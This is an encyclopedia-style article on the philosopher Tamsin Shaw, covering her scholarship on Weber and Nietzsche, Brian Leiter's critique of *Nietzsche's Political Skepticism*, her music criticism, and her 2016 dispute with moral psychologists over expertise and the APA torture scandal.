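# Tamsin Shaw: from Nietzsche scholarship to criticism of behavioral science

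## Education, academic posts and early scholarship

Tamsin Shaw is a political philosopher at New York University (NYU). She wrote *Nietzsche's Political Skepticism* (2007), a study of the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's (1844–1900) views on the authority of the state. People outside Nietzsche studies know her mostly from the *New York Review of Books*, where she reviewed philosophy and opera before turning to criticism of psychologists in 2016.

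Shaw took her BA and PhD at Cambridge. On her website's *About* page, she lists three posts before NYU: junior research fellow at King's College, Cambridge (an early-career research post); assistant professor of political theory in Princeton's Politics Department; and member of the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton that is independent of the university.

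At Princeton she held the Laurance S. Rockefeller University Preceptorship (her page has the common misspelling "Lawrence"), an award that a faculty member holds alongside the job. Hannah Newman, writing for Princeton's Office of the Dean of the Faculty, reported that preceptorships beginning in July 2026 last three years and include one semester of leave at full salary and an annual research fund. The terms may have been different in Shaw's time.

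Shaw gives no years for her degrees or these posts, and neither does the Center for Ballet and the Arts' profile *About Tamsin Shaw*, on an NYU site. Those years and the title of her dissertation remain unestablished, and it is unclear whether she went to the Institute before, during or after her time at the university. She had moved to NYU by October 1, 2013, when Brian Leiter (2013), a Nietzsche scholar at the University of Chicago, described her as being there in a blog post.

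Shaw is Associate Professor of European and Mediterranean Studies and Philosophy at NYU. *Tamsin Shaw*, an author note on the national security website Just Security, shortens this to Philosophy and European Studies. European and Mediterranean Studies is an area-studies field, where people trained in history, politics or literature teach about one part of the world. Her role in philosophy seems fairly light. In *Where to go for a PhD focused on Nietzsche*, Leiter (2024) counted her among three senior NYU faculty with interests in Nietzsche, but said that only John Richardson had worked on Nietzsche in recent years. Leiter, who teaches elsewhere, added that Shaw had supervised no graduate students in philosophy, though he hedged this claim.

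### The right to rule and the power to be believed

Three easily confused terms matter for Shaw's work on politics. *Legitimacy* is a state's right to rule, as distinct from its power to make people obey or believe that it has that right. Some philosophers, including Leiter in a review of *Nietzsche's Political Skepticism*, call this "normative legitimacy". *Normative authority* is the standing of a value or rule that people have good reason to accept, whoever enforces it. *Ideological power* is the power of a state or other body to shape the beliefs by which people judge it.

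Suppose the residents' committee of an apartment building bans loud music after eleven. The ban has normative authority because the neighbors need to sleep and so have good reason to accept it. It would keep that authority even if the committee dissolved. Whether the committee has any right to make rules and fine people is a separate question, the small-scale counterpart of legitimacy. If the committee also writes the building's only newsletter, and years of reading it convince everyone that a good neighbor never questions the committee, then the committee has ideological power. The residents' approval may be sincere and unanimous, but it would still be poor evidence that the committee has a right to run the building.

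The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used a less demanding notion, *perceived* legitimacy, which amounts to the capacity to secure obedience. In *Max Weber on Democracy*, an article in the journal *Constellations*, Shaw (2008) asks whether, on Weber's account, the people can have any political power in a modern state.

Shaw starts with *Herrschaft*, which translators now tend to render as "domination". Weber defined it as the probability that a group of people will obey certain commands, whatever their motives, from dull habit to a calculation of advantage. Shaw therefore prefers "rule", which covers both brutality and voluntary submission. A direct democracy, in which everyone decides by common consent, has no rulers in this sense, but Weber thought it possible only in small, simple states without large inequalities of status. Bigger states need technical officials, parties form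 to compete for office, and whoever wins becomes a ruler.

What would anyone need, then, in order to have political power? Shaw extracts four conditions from Weber's writings:

- the ability to choose coherently among possible ends;
- an understanding of the means to those ends;
- the physical power to carry the means out;
- perceived legitimacy, so that others obey.

Ordinary voters already fail the first two. Weber thought political judgment comes from long practice in forming intentions and seeing how they turn out, and that modern economies, wars and bureaucracies are opaque even to people who have had this practice. Voters who lack it respond emotionally, and party machines manage them. As Shaw reads him, Weber worried less about who holds power than about whether anyone does, meaning whether human intentions still direct the state. He therefore proposed a compromise, "plebiscitary leadership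 democracy", in which the people elect a charismatic leader who imposes values on the bureaucracy on their behalf.

Shaw accepts much of this, including that direct democracy is unworkable in large states and that some people will always have more personal control over politics than others. But Weber's compromise looks like the only way out only if democracy has to make people free, and she rejects that premise. She argues that his idea of freedom comes from his own account of Calvinism in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, where the believer, alone before God, organizes a whole life around a single purpose. Without God this becomes an ideal of meaningful action, and in a mass state only a few leaders have any chance of living up to it, so democracy cannot provide that kind of freedom to everyone.

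So Shaw thinks democrats should stop promising it. She draws on the classicist Josiah Ober, who argues that the Greek *demokratia* meant a people's collective capacity to get things done in public life. In that older sense of democracy, participation might be valuable because it pools knowledge, or because it makes rulers answer to the values people actually hold.

She also uses Weber's sociology of religion to question his political writings, in which leaders simply choose their values and persuade everyone else through personal authority. The sociology of religion gives a much subtler account, in which values change gradually along with the material conditions of life and whole systems of belief. Shaw likens this to Nietzsche's *Genealogy of Morality*, in which people's values grow out of psychological processes that they can never fully inspect. If values form this way, a charismatic leader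 cannot install new ones at will, and Weber's solution looks doubtful on his own terms.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held an elitist theory of democracy much like Weber's, objected to this sort of hopefulness. He wrote in 1942 that the people may be wise in the long run, but history is a succession of short runs, and if politicians can fool the people step by step into things they do not want, their later wisdom changes nothing. Shaw replies that this objection defeats only a justification of democracy based on the freedom it brings. She argues that one can justify democratic power by its longer-term benefits and justify protection from manipulation separately, on liberal grounds. Schumpeter's point then supports a more participatory liberal democracy.

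The reply works logically, but it depends heavily on protecting people's values from manipulation. If a government helped form the values its people avow, it is responding to itself when it answers to those values. Shaw sees this difficulty, since she wants people's ethical commitments kept as far as possible from "ideological manipulation", but she does not discuss which institutions would protect them. This is the newsletter problem again, and the article leaves it unresolved.

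### Consolation after religion

The Weber article ends with the hope that a second look at ancient democracy might free modern readers from "inherited post-Christian encumbrances". Shaw's later papers deal with other such inheritances, namely expectations that made sense to people who believed in God and that have outlasted the belief. The Center for Ballet and the Arts describes her interest as "the intersection of art, religion and politics". The question that connects the three seems to be what, if anything, can replace religion as a source of purpose and consolation, and whether an unbeliever can honestly accept the replacement.

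*The "Last Man" Problem* (Shaw, 2014), a chapter in a collection on Nietzsche as a political philosopher, takes its title from a figure in the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. The last man wants comfort, entertainment and an agreeable death, and regards suffering purely as something to eradicate. Leiter, who discussed the typescript on his blog with Shaw's permission, sets out the argument in detail. On Shaw's reading, Nietzsche feared that people would become unwilling to suffer, or to make others suffer, for the great goals they themselves think make human life worth something. She finds the same contempt for such people in Weber's line about "specialists without spirit, sensualists without heart".

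Shaw finds in both Nietzsche and Weber the idea that people can stay committed to aims beyond pleasure only if they feel that human suffering has, overall, some justification. She calls this psychological need the "theodicy-demand"; a theodicy is an explanation of why a good and all-powerful God allows suffering. When nothing meets the need, existing suffering seems excessive, and reducing it becomes the main aim. For Weber this was also a political problem, because governments cannot exercise power without imposing suffering on their subjects, and a secular government cannot cite a divine purpose for doing so.

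Shaw considers two responses to suffering. One is to forget it in states of ecstasy, as Nietzsche suggested in *The Birth of Tragedy*, but such states are brief and nobody can function in them. The other is to find new purposes grand enough to justify the pain. Nietzsche proposed superhuman goals, and Shaw thinks the more inhumane parts of his thought follow from that proposal. Leiter suspects her of taking Zarathustra's rhetoric too seriously here. Weber looked to charisma, which he also hoped would rescue politics from the bureaucrats.

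Shaw herself rejects most of the demand to justify suffering, arguing that only suffering someone intends to inflict calls for justification. In her view, illness, bereavement and the fear of death may be unbearable, but their lack of justification should not trouble anyone. A person who is troubled by it is still thinking as though some agent had sent them.

Leiter called the paper "profound and important" and said it had deeply affected his own thinking, but this last step did not persuade him. Shaw had introduced the theodicy-demand as a fact of psychology but answered it with a claim about what it is reasonable to want. Nietzsche's hypothesis was that people who find no meaning in their suffering lose their attachment to life, reasonably or not, so telling them that their demand rests on a theological mistake may not help them.

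The objection seriously weakens Shaw's reply to Nietzsche but, as Leiter allows, does less damage to her reply to Weber. Weber held that the modern world was losing its belief in supernatural agency, and if the demand depends on that belief, he had no good reason to call it inevitable. Her distinction also matters for politics, even if it comforts nobody. Prison sentences and wars involve people who mean to inflict suffering, so the state must still justify them and cannot treat them as part of the general sadness of life. Unintended hardship caused by a policy, such as job losses after a rise in interest rates, is harder to classify.

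Shaw gave a talk about death at a Harvard conference and put it online soon afterwards, according to her blog post of November 2013. She says that death is one of the things that need no justification. In *What did the Missa solemnis mean to Adorno?* (2013), Shaw defends an essay by the German philosopher and music critic Theodor Adorno (1903–1969) on Beethoven's setting of the Mass. The pianist and critic Charles Rosen had called that essay the "most spectacular critical failure" of Adorno's Beethoven studies. Shaw says she is no scholar of Adorno and certainly none of Beethoven, and admits that she wanted to save face because she had recognized her own experience of the work in Adorno's.

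Adorno thought that European culture could not face death as a physical fact, as corpses and their smell, and that art and philosophy kept presenting it as a passage to something higher. Shaw stresses that he objected to this both because it is false and because, after Auschwitz, it is a way of looking away from what people have a duty to see. He thought musical form could have a similar effect. When a piece resolves all its tensions, the individual voice disappears into a perfect whole, and the listener takes this for transcendence. Beethoven knew how much of this was technique, and once remarked that effects people attribute to a composer's natural genius often come from the correct handling of diminished seventh chords.

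Adorno thinks the trick fails in the *Missa solemnis*. The chorus keeps repeating the word "Credo", "I believe". Rosen hears this as an emphatic affirmation of faith, while Adorno hears something more like an isolated man trying to convince himself and others. Rosen dismissed Adorno's interpretation as a "cheap joke", but Shaw says it matched her own first impression. In the last movement, trumpets and timpani break in with a military theme, and the prayer for peace sounds to her like a human community pleading for a humane world. She acknowledges that something is also lost, because listeners want Beethoven to transport them, as Bach does in the Mass in B minor, and he declines to do so after showing that he can.

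Nobody can prove either reading, and Shaw says that the music and the words may not settle the matter. She defends Adorno's reading because it lets unbelievers make sense of the work without faking a religious feeling. This is a better reason for wanting the reading to be true than for thinking that it is. Rosen, who pointed to the endless crossing scales at the end of the Credo as an audible image of eternity, could grant her point without changing his mind. But Shaw claims only that a reading which achieves this much is no spectacular failure, and that seems right.

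Shaw's 2015 fellowship at the Center for Ballet and the Arts dealt with Richard Wagner, whom Adorno had attacked for celebrating death as the greatest good. Wagner's contemporaries found his music shockingly erotic, but he thought his theory of musical expression required opera to exclude ballet, and with it the erotic body on stage. According to the Center, Shaw examined what cultural changes were needed before Wagner's heirs, particularly Debussy, could reunite music and ballet in an openly erotic art without wholly sacrificing the sublimated meaning he had intended. Like the Adorno talk, the project concerned sublimation, but of desire rather than death. The Center's description of it shows little sign of politics.

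## Nietzsche's Political Skepticism, 2007

Nietzsche attacked morality, culture and religion at length but never systematically set out what followed for government, which has long frustrated political theorists. Shaw offers an explanation in her 159-page book *Nietzsche's Political Skepticism*. According to the publisher's summary, she holds that his insights entail *political skepticism*, the doubt that a secular state can rest on genuine normative authority.

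The argument she finds in him goes like this:

1. A stable state needs broad agreement about values among its people, because it cannot rule by force alone.
2. Religion once supplied that agreement, but religious belief is dying out.
3. A secular state can manufacture agreement itself, especially through its control of education, and nothing else is left that could produce it.
4. A state that does this then appeals to beliefs it has planted, so people's approval does not show that it has a right to rule. Shaw calls this "political self-justification".
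5. Even if there are moral truths and somebody knows them, most people cannot recognize who that is, so the truths have no effect on politics.

In Shaw's reading, Nietzsche thinks that stable political authority and values independent of the state are both necessary, but he cannot see how a secular society could have them together.

The point about recognition carries much of the weight, because it should trouble even a reader who is sure that moral truth exists. Someone who knows no medicine can still choose a surgeon sensibly, since operations go well or badly and surgeons broadly agree on who is competent. A citizen looking for an expert on justice has no such evidence. Believers at least had priests, whose standing they recognized whether or not the priests deserved it. (Who may claim moral expertise is also an issue in Shaw's later criticism of psychologists.)

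### Burckhardt and the predatory state

Shaw opens her first chapter in 1873, with Otto von Bismarck defending his campaign against the political power of the Catholic Church in Germany. He told the Prussian Chamber of Peers that the conflict was an age-old contest for power between kings and priests, not a struggle between faith and unbelief. Nietzsche already expected religion to die out, but he did not celebrate the state's victory, and in his writings he became increasingly wary of the state's influence over what people believe.

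Shaw traces this wariness to the founding of the new German Reich and to the historian Jacob Burckhardt, Nietzsche's colleague at the University of Basel. Burckhardt thought that political power, which coerces people, could always conflict with culture, whose norms have authority without coercion. Shaw connects his view with Nietzsche's later description, in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, of the original state as a "pack of blond beasts of prey" falling on a vulnerable population. The image shows hostility to the state, though it depicts violence rather than persuasion.

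Shaw uses *ideology* to mean beliefs that a state manufactures to keep its power. She objects that the state does not aim at the truth when it produces these beliefs, even if they happen to be true. A government that teaches children to respect property, for example, may be teaching them something true, but it would have taught something else if that had served it better.

In Shaw's view, this concern separates Nietzsche from political realists, who think that questions about true values don't help decide whether a state is legitimate. (Political realism is a different doctrine from moral realism, discussed below.) Some realists only describe how states pursue power, as Nietzsche often did. Others hold that all values are expressions of power, which leaves no difference between a genuine norm and propaganda. Still others say that politics *should* pursue only power, a view readers have often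 attributed to Nietzsche because of his phrase "will to power". Shaw thinks he cannot have held either of the last two views, because he wanted to protect people's independence from state ideology and valued things that the state threatened. But he did not want to overthrow the state, since the human achievements he cared about depended on stable authority.

Leiter's review is the fullest published response to the book. He finds the discussion of Burckhardt illuminating and accepts that Nietzsche would surely have known his friend's views, but he does not think Shaw has shown that Nietzsche adopted them. Shaw writes that for Nietzsche, "as for Burckhardt", genuine normative authority has to be able to counter the state's ideological hold, but Leiter points out that she cites no passage from Nietzsche to support this.

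### One passage, two readings

Much of the disagreement concerns section 472 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878). It is in the chapter "A Glance at the State", one of the few places where Nietzsche discusses politics at length. He says that non-democratic governments find religion useful because it keeps the peace by calming people in times of loss and fear, so they try to win over the priests. He writes, "Without the assistance of the priests even now no power can become 'legitimate'", and adds that Napoleon understood this.

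In a democracy, Nietzsche continues, religion gradually becomes a private matter. Sects multiply, and eventually the state and religion turn against each other. If the anti-religious side wins, people also stop revering the state, which had owed some of its mystery to religion, and society starts to drift towards a kind of anarchy. Nietzsche ends the section by hoping that people's "prudence and self-interest" will preserve the state for some time yet.

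Shaw cites this section to support her claim that modern states cannot survive on direct coercion and must constantly work to keep people's acceptance of norms, laws and obligations. She also uses it to support her larger account, in which a state that has lost its priests has to produce that acceptance by itself. Leiter counts nine citations of the passage in her book, more than of any other, and thinks she reads too much into it. He considers it almost entirely a description of how religion helps some states survive and how democracy weakens that help. In his view, the one normative statement, the hope at the end, shows that Nietzsche cared about stable political authority, but not that he cared whether such authority was justified or worried about states manufacturing belief.

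Leiter adds that section 441 of the same book, which Shaw cites alongside 472, counts against her reading. Nietzsche says there that coercion no longer works, but he is lamenting the end of unconditional subordination, without which "the world will be poorer". Leiter takes him to mean that some cultural achievements are possible only where people submit completely to another's will. This regret fits poorly with the view that Nietzsche's main fear is the state's hold over people's minds.

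Leiter's reading is closer to the text. The quotation marks around "legitimate" do suggest that Nietzsche distinguished having a right to rule from getting priests to say so, which supports Shaw's reading slightly more than Leiter allows. But a cynic can recognize that difference without being troubled by it.

Leiter also objects more broadly to Shaw's choice of texts. She relies overwhelmingly on works and notebooks from the 1870s, and he finds no evidence in the mature books that Nietzsche was asking how a secular state could have legitimate authority. Shaw argues that Nietzsche opposed state power partly out of a commitment to intellectual freedom, which she describes as "rational self-determination, through the discovery of factual and normative truths". Leiter replies that *Human, All Too Human* comes from a period when Nietzsche was unusually enthusiastic about science and reason, and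 that Nietzsche soon began to doubt how much reason can do in practical life.

Shaw also cites *Beyond Good and Evil*, a later work, but the free philosophers in it experiment and reject the ideal of a safe and comfortable life for everyone. Leiter says their freedom has little to do with reasoning their way to moral truths. He also accuses Shaw of quoting *The Gay Science* selectively. She uses a phrase from section 335 as evidence that Nietzsche believed in self-determination, but leaves out that the people who "create themselves" in that passage do so by studying what is lawful and necessary in the world. The passage raises the puzzle of how anyone can be self-determining in a world of necessity.

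### From secular religion to moral truth

Shaw's second chapter deals with Nietzsche's first book, *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), which she reads as an attempt to found a secular religion. If most people cannot follow philosophers' insights, art might persuade them instead. The insights would still be justified by reason and would need art only to gain influence. Nietzsche came to see this project as futile, which in Shaw's account left philosophers without a way to reach the public.

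Leiter finds both the project and its failure plausible but disputes its purpose. *The Birth of Tragedy* is a polemic against Socratic rationalism, so it would be a strange way to convey rational insight. Its central problem, which Nietzsche inherited from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, is how life can be bearable despite senseless suffering. Leiter is surprised that Shaw never mentions this problem. Her later chapter on the last man is largely about it, though his criticism may not have prompted that.

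In the third chapter Shaw argues that Nietzsche held inconsistent views about whether truth and knowledge are possible but remained interested in discovering factual truth. Leiter considers this the most successful of her three chapters on truth, the other two of which are about morality. *Moral realists* believe there are objective moral truths, and *moral anti-realists* deny this. If Nietzsche was an anti-realist, he could hardly have worried that the public would fail to recognize the philosophers who knew the moral truth, because there would be no such truth for them to know.

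Shaw's fourth chapter therefore argues against the anti-realist reading, mainly by claiming that it fits badly with Nietzsche's other beliefs. She says his objection to political self-justification makes sense only if he valued people's freedom to work out their own values. He also constantly made judgments that sound objective, which an anti-realist has to explain.

Leiter has a stake in this dispute, since Shaw is arguing partly against him. He replies that there is little evidence for the objection to self-justification or for the kind of freedom behind it. Shaw says that people can understand and modify what basically determines their values, but she supports this with a single line from *Human, All Too Human* and the authority of other commentators. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Leiter interprets Nietzsche as thinking that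 each person has a largely fixed psychological and physical constitution, from which their values grow like fruit on a tree. People may change within limits, but not by reasoning about themselves.

In his book *Nietzsche on Morality* (2002), Leiter had already offered an explanation for Nietzsche's objective-sounding judgments. Nietzsche wanted to free certain readers from a morality that was bad for them. If he thought no rational argument could convert them to his values, he had good reason to browbeat them instead. In *The Gay Science* he says that what now decides against Christianity is "our taste, no longer our reasons". Shaw cites Leiter's statement of the problem but does not discuss his solution.

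Leiter is most troubled by Shaw's silence about passages in which Nietzsche seems to deny moral truth outright. Zarathustra says that people gave themselves their good and evil rather than finding it. In *Daybreak* Nietzsche predicts that the belief in an ethical significance of the world will one day seem no more meaningful than talk of the sun's masculinity or femininity. In a notebook he praises the Greek Sophists for seeing that it is "a swindle to talk of 'truth' in this field". He also compares moral people to astrologers, who imagine that the stars revolve around human fate. The last comparison is especially awkward for Shaw because it comes from *Human, All Too Human*, so she cannot dismiss it as a late change of mind.

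Leiter allows that Shaw's indirect strategy could leave anti-realists with a conflict to explain, but these passages would remain. Her third chapter weakens the strategy further, because if Nietzsche was inconsistent about truth in general, it would not be very surprising if his denials of moral truth conflicted with something else he believed.

In the fifth chapter, Shaw develops the realist alternative, on which Nietzsche must be offering universally valid reasons for his new values. She uses section 186 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where he tells philosophers to study many moralities before trying to give morality a foundation. Shaw thinks the purpose is to distinguish genuine justifications from rationalizations of local prejudice. Leiter agrees that Nietzsche mocks the rationalizations but finds no sign that Nietzsche thought there were any genuine justifications. In section 187, Nietzsche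 says the value of moral judgments lies in what they reveal about the people who make them.

Shaw also argues that Nietzsche would be a political skeptic even if the realist reading failed. An anti-realist Nietzsche, she says, could not coherently explain how a state's authority might rest on his own values. Leiter replies that this is a problem only for someone trying to ground political authority, and he is not persuaded that Nietzsche ever was. His reply works against Shaw's main use of the point in her fourth chapter, where she presents the incoherence as another reason to doubt the anti-realist reading. It is less effective against her claim that even an anti-realist Nietzsche would be a skeptic, because a person's values may be unable to support a state whether or not that person has tried to ground one in them.

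### Praise and rival readings

Leiter still called it "the best book on Nietzsche's political theory I have ever read", though it had not persuaded him. He said that philosophers find most political theorists' books on Nietzsche unreadable but that this one was an exception. He praised Shaw's generosity to other scholars and singled out her criticism of Nadeem Hussain, who reads Nietzsche as treating values as a kind of fiction. Leiter (2008) announced the review on his blog in *Nietzsche's Relationship to Political Philosophy*, where he remarked that he did not waste time on detailed critiques of insignificant work. The political science journal *Perspectives on Politics* had also reviewed the book that August.

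Shaw and Leiter agree on more than his lengthy objections suggest. She concedes that Nietzsche had contempt for normative political theory and never developed his scattered political remarks into such a theory. She thinks he refrained because he saw that political consensus would require unacceptable manipulation. Leiter offers the simpler explanation that Nietzsche had no political philosophy, regarded politics as debased, and wrote for a few select readers whose view of morality he hoped to change.

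In *Nietzsche's Great Politics* (2016), Hugo Drochon rejects the premise they share and argues that Nietzsche did have a positive politics. He looks for it in the letters, the notebooks and the lectures on Plato as well as the published books. Drochon's Nietzsche expects the nation-state to decay and private companies to take over its functions. He hopes for a united continental Europe under a new international elite, with a "party of life" to spread life-affirming values. *Maximizing Amor Fati* (2024), an article in *The Review of Politics*, credits Drochon with substantial evidence that Nietzsche engaged with practical politics.

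That evidence counts against the idea that Nietzsche was indifferent to politics, but it gives Shaw's reading little support. Someone who hopes that an elite will remake everyone's values seems unlikely to object to manufactured belief. Drochon's account also leaves it unclear whether the party would govern by law or only have influence. If it governed, it would face Shaw's problem, because the people under it would need some way to tell whether its values deserved their acceptance.

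Donovan Miyasaki, whose two 2022 books are the subject of *Maximizing Amor Fati*, tries to eliminate the problem. He argues that Nietzsche's critique leaves no moral foundations for the state, and hence no tension between legitimacy in practice and in principle. In his view, a state is legitimate if it has the right effects, which he measures by its capacity to produce people capable of *amor fati*, the love of one's fate. He says that politics has always manufactured its subjects and should now do so consciously, for egalitarian ends.

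This gives the state the power that Shaw's Nietzsche refuses it. People whose government has raised them to love their fate will probably not complain about that government. Miyasaki could reply that *amor fati* is a real psychological achievement and more than contentment. But somebody has to judge whether a population has achieved it, and the state may also have shaped that person's judgment. Miyasaki tells his readers not to worry about what Nietzsche really intended, so his argument responds more to Shaw's problem than to her interpretation.

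### What survives if Leiter is right

The evidence reviewed above makes it likely that Nietzsche was a moral anti-realist who never asked what gives a secular state the right to rule. If so, the book fails as an account of what worried him. But its argument about secular states does not depend on who first thought of it, and some of it holds up well.

Even Leiter's own work supports the claim that citizens cannot identify moral experts. In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement in Nietzsche*, Leiter (2009) points out that philosophers have reached no rational consensus on any basic moral proposition after two thousand years. They still disagree about whether right action depends on a person's reasons or on the consequences, and, if on the consequences, which ones matter. He reads Nietzsche as concluding that there are no moral facts for them to agree on. Shaw's claim requires only the disagreement,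 because the public has little chance of working out which experts are right if the experts cannot settle it themselves.

An anti-realist could reach something like political skepticism by another argument. In the same paper Leiter says that, for Nietzsche, there are objective facts about what is good or bad *for* a particular kind of person, even though nothing is morally good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the idea with Cornaro, an Italian who recommended his meager diet to everyone as the way to a long life. Nietzsche thought the diet suited Cornaro only because he had an extraordinarily slow metabolism. If moralities are like diets, a whole population could agree on one only if some people accepted values that were bad for them, and a state that relied on such agreement would depend on their mistake. Leiter later gave up the claim that Nietzsche believed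 in objective facts of this kind, so the argument may not be available to Nietzsche, but others could make it.

Shaw's first premise, that stable rule needs agreement on values, looks weaker. Section 472 ends with people preserving the state out of prudence, which requires no shared values beyond a dislike of chaos. Shaw could reply that prudence preserves the state only temporarily, and Nietzsche's phrase "for some time yet" supports that reply. But a reading of Nietzsche cannot settle whether secular states can last on self-interest and habit, which is a question for historians and political scientists.

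The complaint against ideological power is weakened most by anti-realism about values. If no values have genuine authority, it is hard to say what is wrong with getting one's values from the state rather than from parents or neighbors. An anti-realist may hate the idea, but only as a matter of taste. People can still complain about being misled on matters of fact. If a government falsely teaches schoolchildren that its last war was defensive, they can object without any theory of moral truth.

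## The New York Review essays and the dispute with psychologists, 2013 to 2016

Shaw's early pieces for the *New York Review of Books* stayed close to her academic interests. In October 2013, she reviewed *The Flame of Eternity*, a book in which the Polish philosopher Krzysztof Michalski looked to Nietzsche for a new path to God. Shaw gave as much space to Nietzsche's distrust of religious feeling. In *Human, All Too Human*, she wrote, he surveyed the art and ideas that had moved him and found only "transfiguring tricks". One trick is to mix opposite emotions to create a sense of depth, as when Raphael adds symbols of Christ's suffering to a serene Madonna. Another is to build a vast church interior that both frightens and delights people, which puts them in the mood for a miracle. Shaw concluded that some readers will always see an El Greco Crucifixion as "just a clever trick in paint",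 while others will go on looking for rapture.

*Wonder Boys?* (Shaw, 2014) reviewed Darrin McMahon's *Divine Fury: A History of Genius*. Shaw opened with the men in research libraries who wear their hair like Einstein's, and thought their imitation revealed something fake in the inherited idea of genius. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2014), where McMahon was vice-president, quoted her remark that the term "genius" has historically led people into "the realms of superstition".

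The following year, Shaw's *Review of Fidelio* (2015) discussed a controversial Salzburg production of Beethoven's opera. She began by complaining that working out what a director means distracts the audience from the music, and that nobody can tell in advance whether the production will make enough sense to be worth the effort.

### The argument about moral expertise

Five months later she published an essay on a very different subject. For *The Psychologists Take Power*, in the issue of February 25, 2016, the *New York Review of Books* listed nine works under review. Five are books on *moral psychology*, the study of how people form moral judgments and what moves them to act on them:

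- Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*;
- Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*;
- Paul Bloom's *Just Babies*;
- Joshua Greene's *Moral Tribes*;
- William Damon and Anne Colby's *The Power of Ideals*.

The other four are two reports on torture, a study of how well psychology experiments replicate, and Michael Matthews's *Head Strong*, about psychology in war. Much of the later dispute was about whether all these belonged in one essay.

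Shaw's essay in the *New York Review of Books* begins with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, who hoped in 1971 that "technologies of behavior" would solve humanity's problems. She says his work attracted CIA funding in 1964, but he could not plausibly claim to be a moral expert. She thinks people began to take psychologists' claims to moral expertise seriously only recently, partly because of neuroscience.

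Her main example is the *dual-process* account of moral judgment. In 2001 Greene, then a graduate student in philosophy, and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen analyzed brain scans of people considering moral dilemmas. In two well-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it kills one person, but would not push someone off a bridge to stop it. Greene and Cohen inferred that moral judgment involves a fast, intuitive process, largely in brain areas associated with emotion, and a slow one in areas associated with reasoning.

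Greene attributed the difference to evolution. Early humans faced violence at close quarters and developed quick reactions to it, whereas impersonal harm leaves people free to weigh the consequences. He considered the slower process superior and took this to support utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

Shaw's objection comes from the philosopher Selim Berker's paper *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. Greene's inference needs three steps:

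1. Quick moral reactions respond to whether a harm is close and personal.
2. Whether a harm is close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. So people should not trust those reactions.

An experiment can support the first step but not the second, which is a moral claim and needs a moral argument. Someone who already accepts the second step has reason to distrust the reactions, wherever in the brain they occur.

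Shaw says that the other psychologists reject Greene's inference to utilitarianism but rely on another moral premise, that good moral judgments are the ones that help people cooperate. She calls this premise Hobbesian because it makes avoiding conflict the first priority. Haidt, for instance, describes six foundations of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) and says that American liberals rely disproportionately on care. He advises them to appreciate the wider range that conservatives use, so that the two sides can work together. Shaw replies that he puts cooperation above the values that divide people but doesn't argue that it should come first. Abolitionists opposed slavery even though this made cooperation between the American states much harder.

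She finds the same premise in Pinker, who hopes for norms that will "render empathy unnecessary", and in Bloom, who thinks reason lets people get beyond the limited sympathies of infancy. Damon and Colby study leaders such as Eleanor Roosevelt and Nelson Mandela and talk of higher moral truths, but Shaw thinks they too mostly want to resolve disagreement.

### From cooperation to torture

Shaw then asks whether a norm of cooperation gives psychologists "a reliable moral compass", and says that recent events in the profession are discouraging. In November 2014 the American Psychological Association (APA) commissioned the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate its role in the interrogation of terrorism suspects. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, usually known as the Hoffman report, concluded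 that APA officials had colluded with the Department of Defense over ethics guidance for psychologists in 2005 and had secretly worked with it for years afterwards. They found that the officials wanted to please the department and deliberately avoided learning more about signs of abuse at Guantánamo Bay.

In the CIA's own program, the contract psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen helped devise and carry out "enhanced interrogation techniques". Shaw cites the Senate Intelligence Committee, which reported in 2014 that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, 83 times. She says the techniques produced no information that interrogators could not have obtained without them, and that Mitchell and Jessen eventually received $81 million.

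Shaw links these events to the books through Martin Seligman, a former APA president. In the 1960s, he found that dogs became passive after repeated electric shocks they could not escape. He called this *learned helplessness*, and it later became the basis of a theory of depression. In 1998, he founded *positive psychology*, a research movement that studies well-being, strengths and resilience.

In December 2001, Mitchell and Kirk Hubbard, who led a CIA research branch, attended a meeting at Seligman's home about countering Islamic extremism. In spring 2002, Seligman discussed learned helplessness with Hubbard and other CIA visitors. That May, he lectured on it to psychologists from SERE (Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape), a program that trains American personnel to survive capture and resist torture. Mitchell and Jessen had both been SERE instructors. Hoffman and colleagues found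 that Mitchell was very interested in using learned helplessness on uncooperative detainees.

Shaw goes beyond the Hoffman report. She says the report detailed the APA's collusion with both the Department of Defense and the CIA in support of torture. The investigators described close relations with the CIA, which paid for joint conferences, but they believed the two APA staff members most involved, who denied knowing about the interrogation program. Shaw also says that the program was "substantially based" on learned helplessness, whereas Hoffman's team said only that Mitchell and others were incorporating the theory into it.

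The third case concerns Seligman, who said he had thought the CIA wanted to help captured Americans. Shaw writes that Hoffman's team did not find this plausible, and quotes their view that it would have been "difficult not to suspect" another purpose. She leaves out their next sentence, in which they wrote that this probably depends on whether it seemed likely in 2002 that the CIA would use SERE techniques in interrogations. They added that they did not know what Seligman had thought at the time. This is a serious omission in a passage about a named person's complicity in torture.

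Shaw connects the other psychologists to Seligman. Haidt and Bloom taught in his graduate program, Pinker advised one of his projects, and Seligman endorsed Damon and Colby's book on its cover. She also notes that Haidt recommended therapy techniques to build students' resilience, as the military does for soldiers, and complained about the lack of conservatives in social psychology. Matthews had reported similar worries in the military about left-wing academics. Shaw concludes that Haidt's priorities "appear to align closely with those of the Department of Defense".

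### Haidt and Pinker reply

In a letter that the *New York Review of Books* printed on April 7, Haidt and Pinker said that no psychologist in the essay claimed special authority over morality. They quoted Pinker's distinction between morality itself, a topic in philosophy, and the human moral sense, a topic in psychology. Haidt had called most of his book "entirely descriptive", and Greene's book had a section asking whether science delivers moral truth, and he answered no. Bloom told them the point was too "screamingly obvious" to write down. They also accused Shaw of misunderstanding the term *cooperation*, which biologists use for behavior that benefits everyone involved. They said psychologists study how cooperation evolved but do not use it as the test of what is right.

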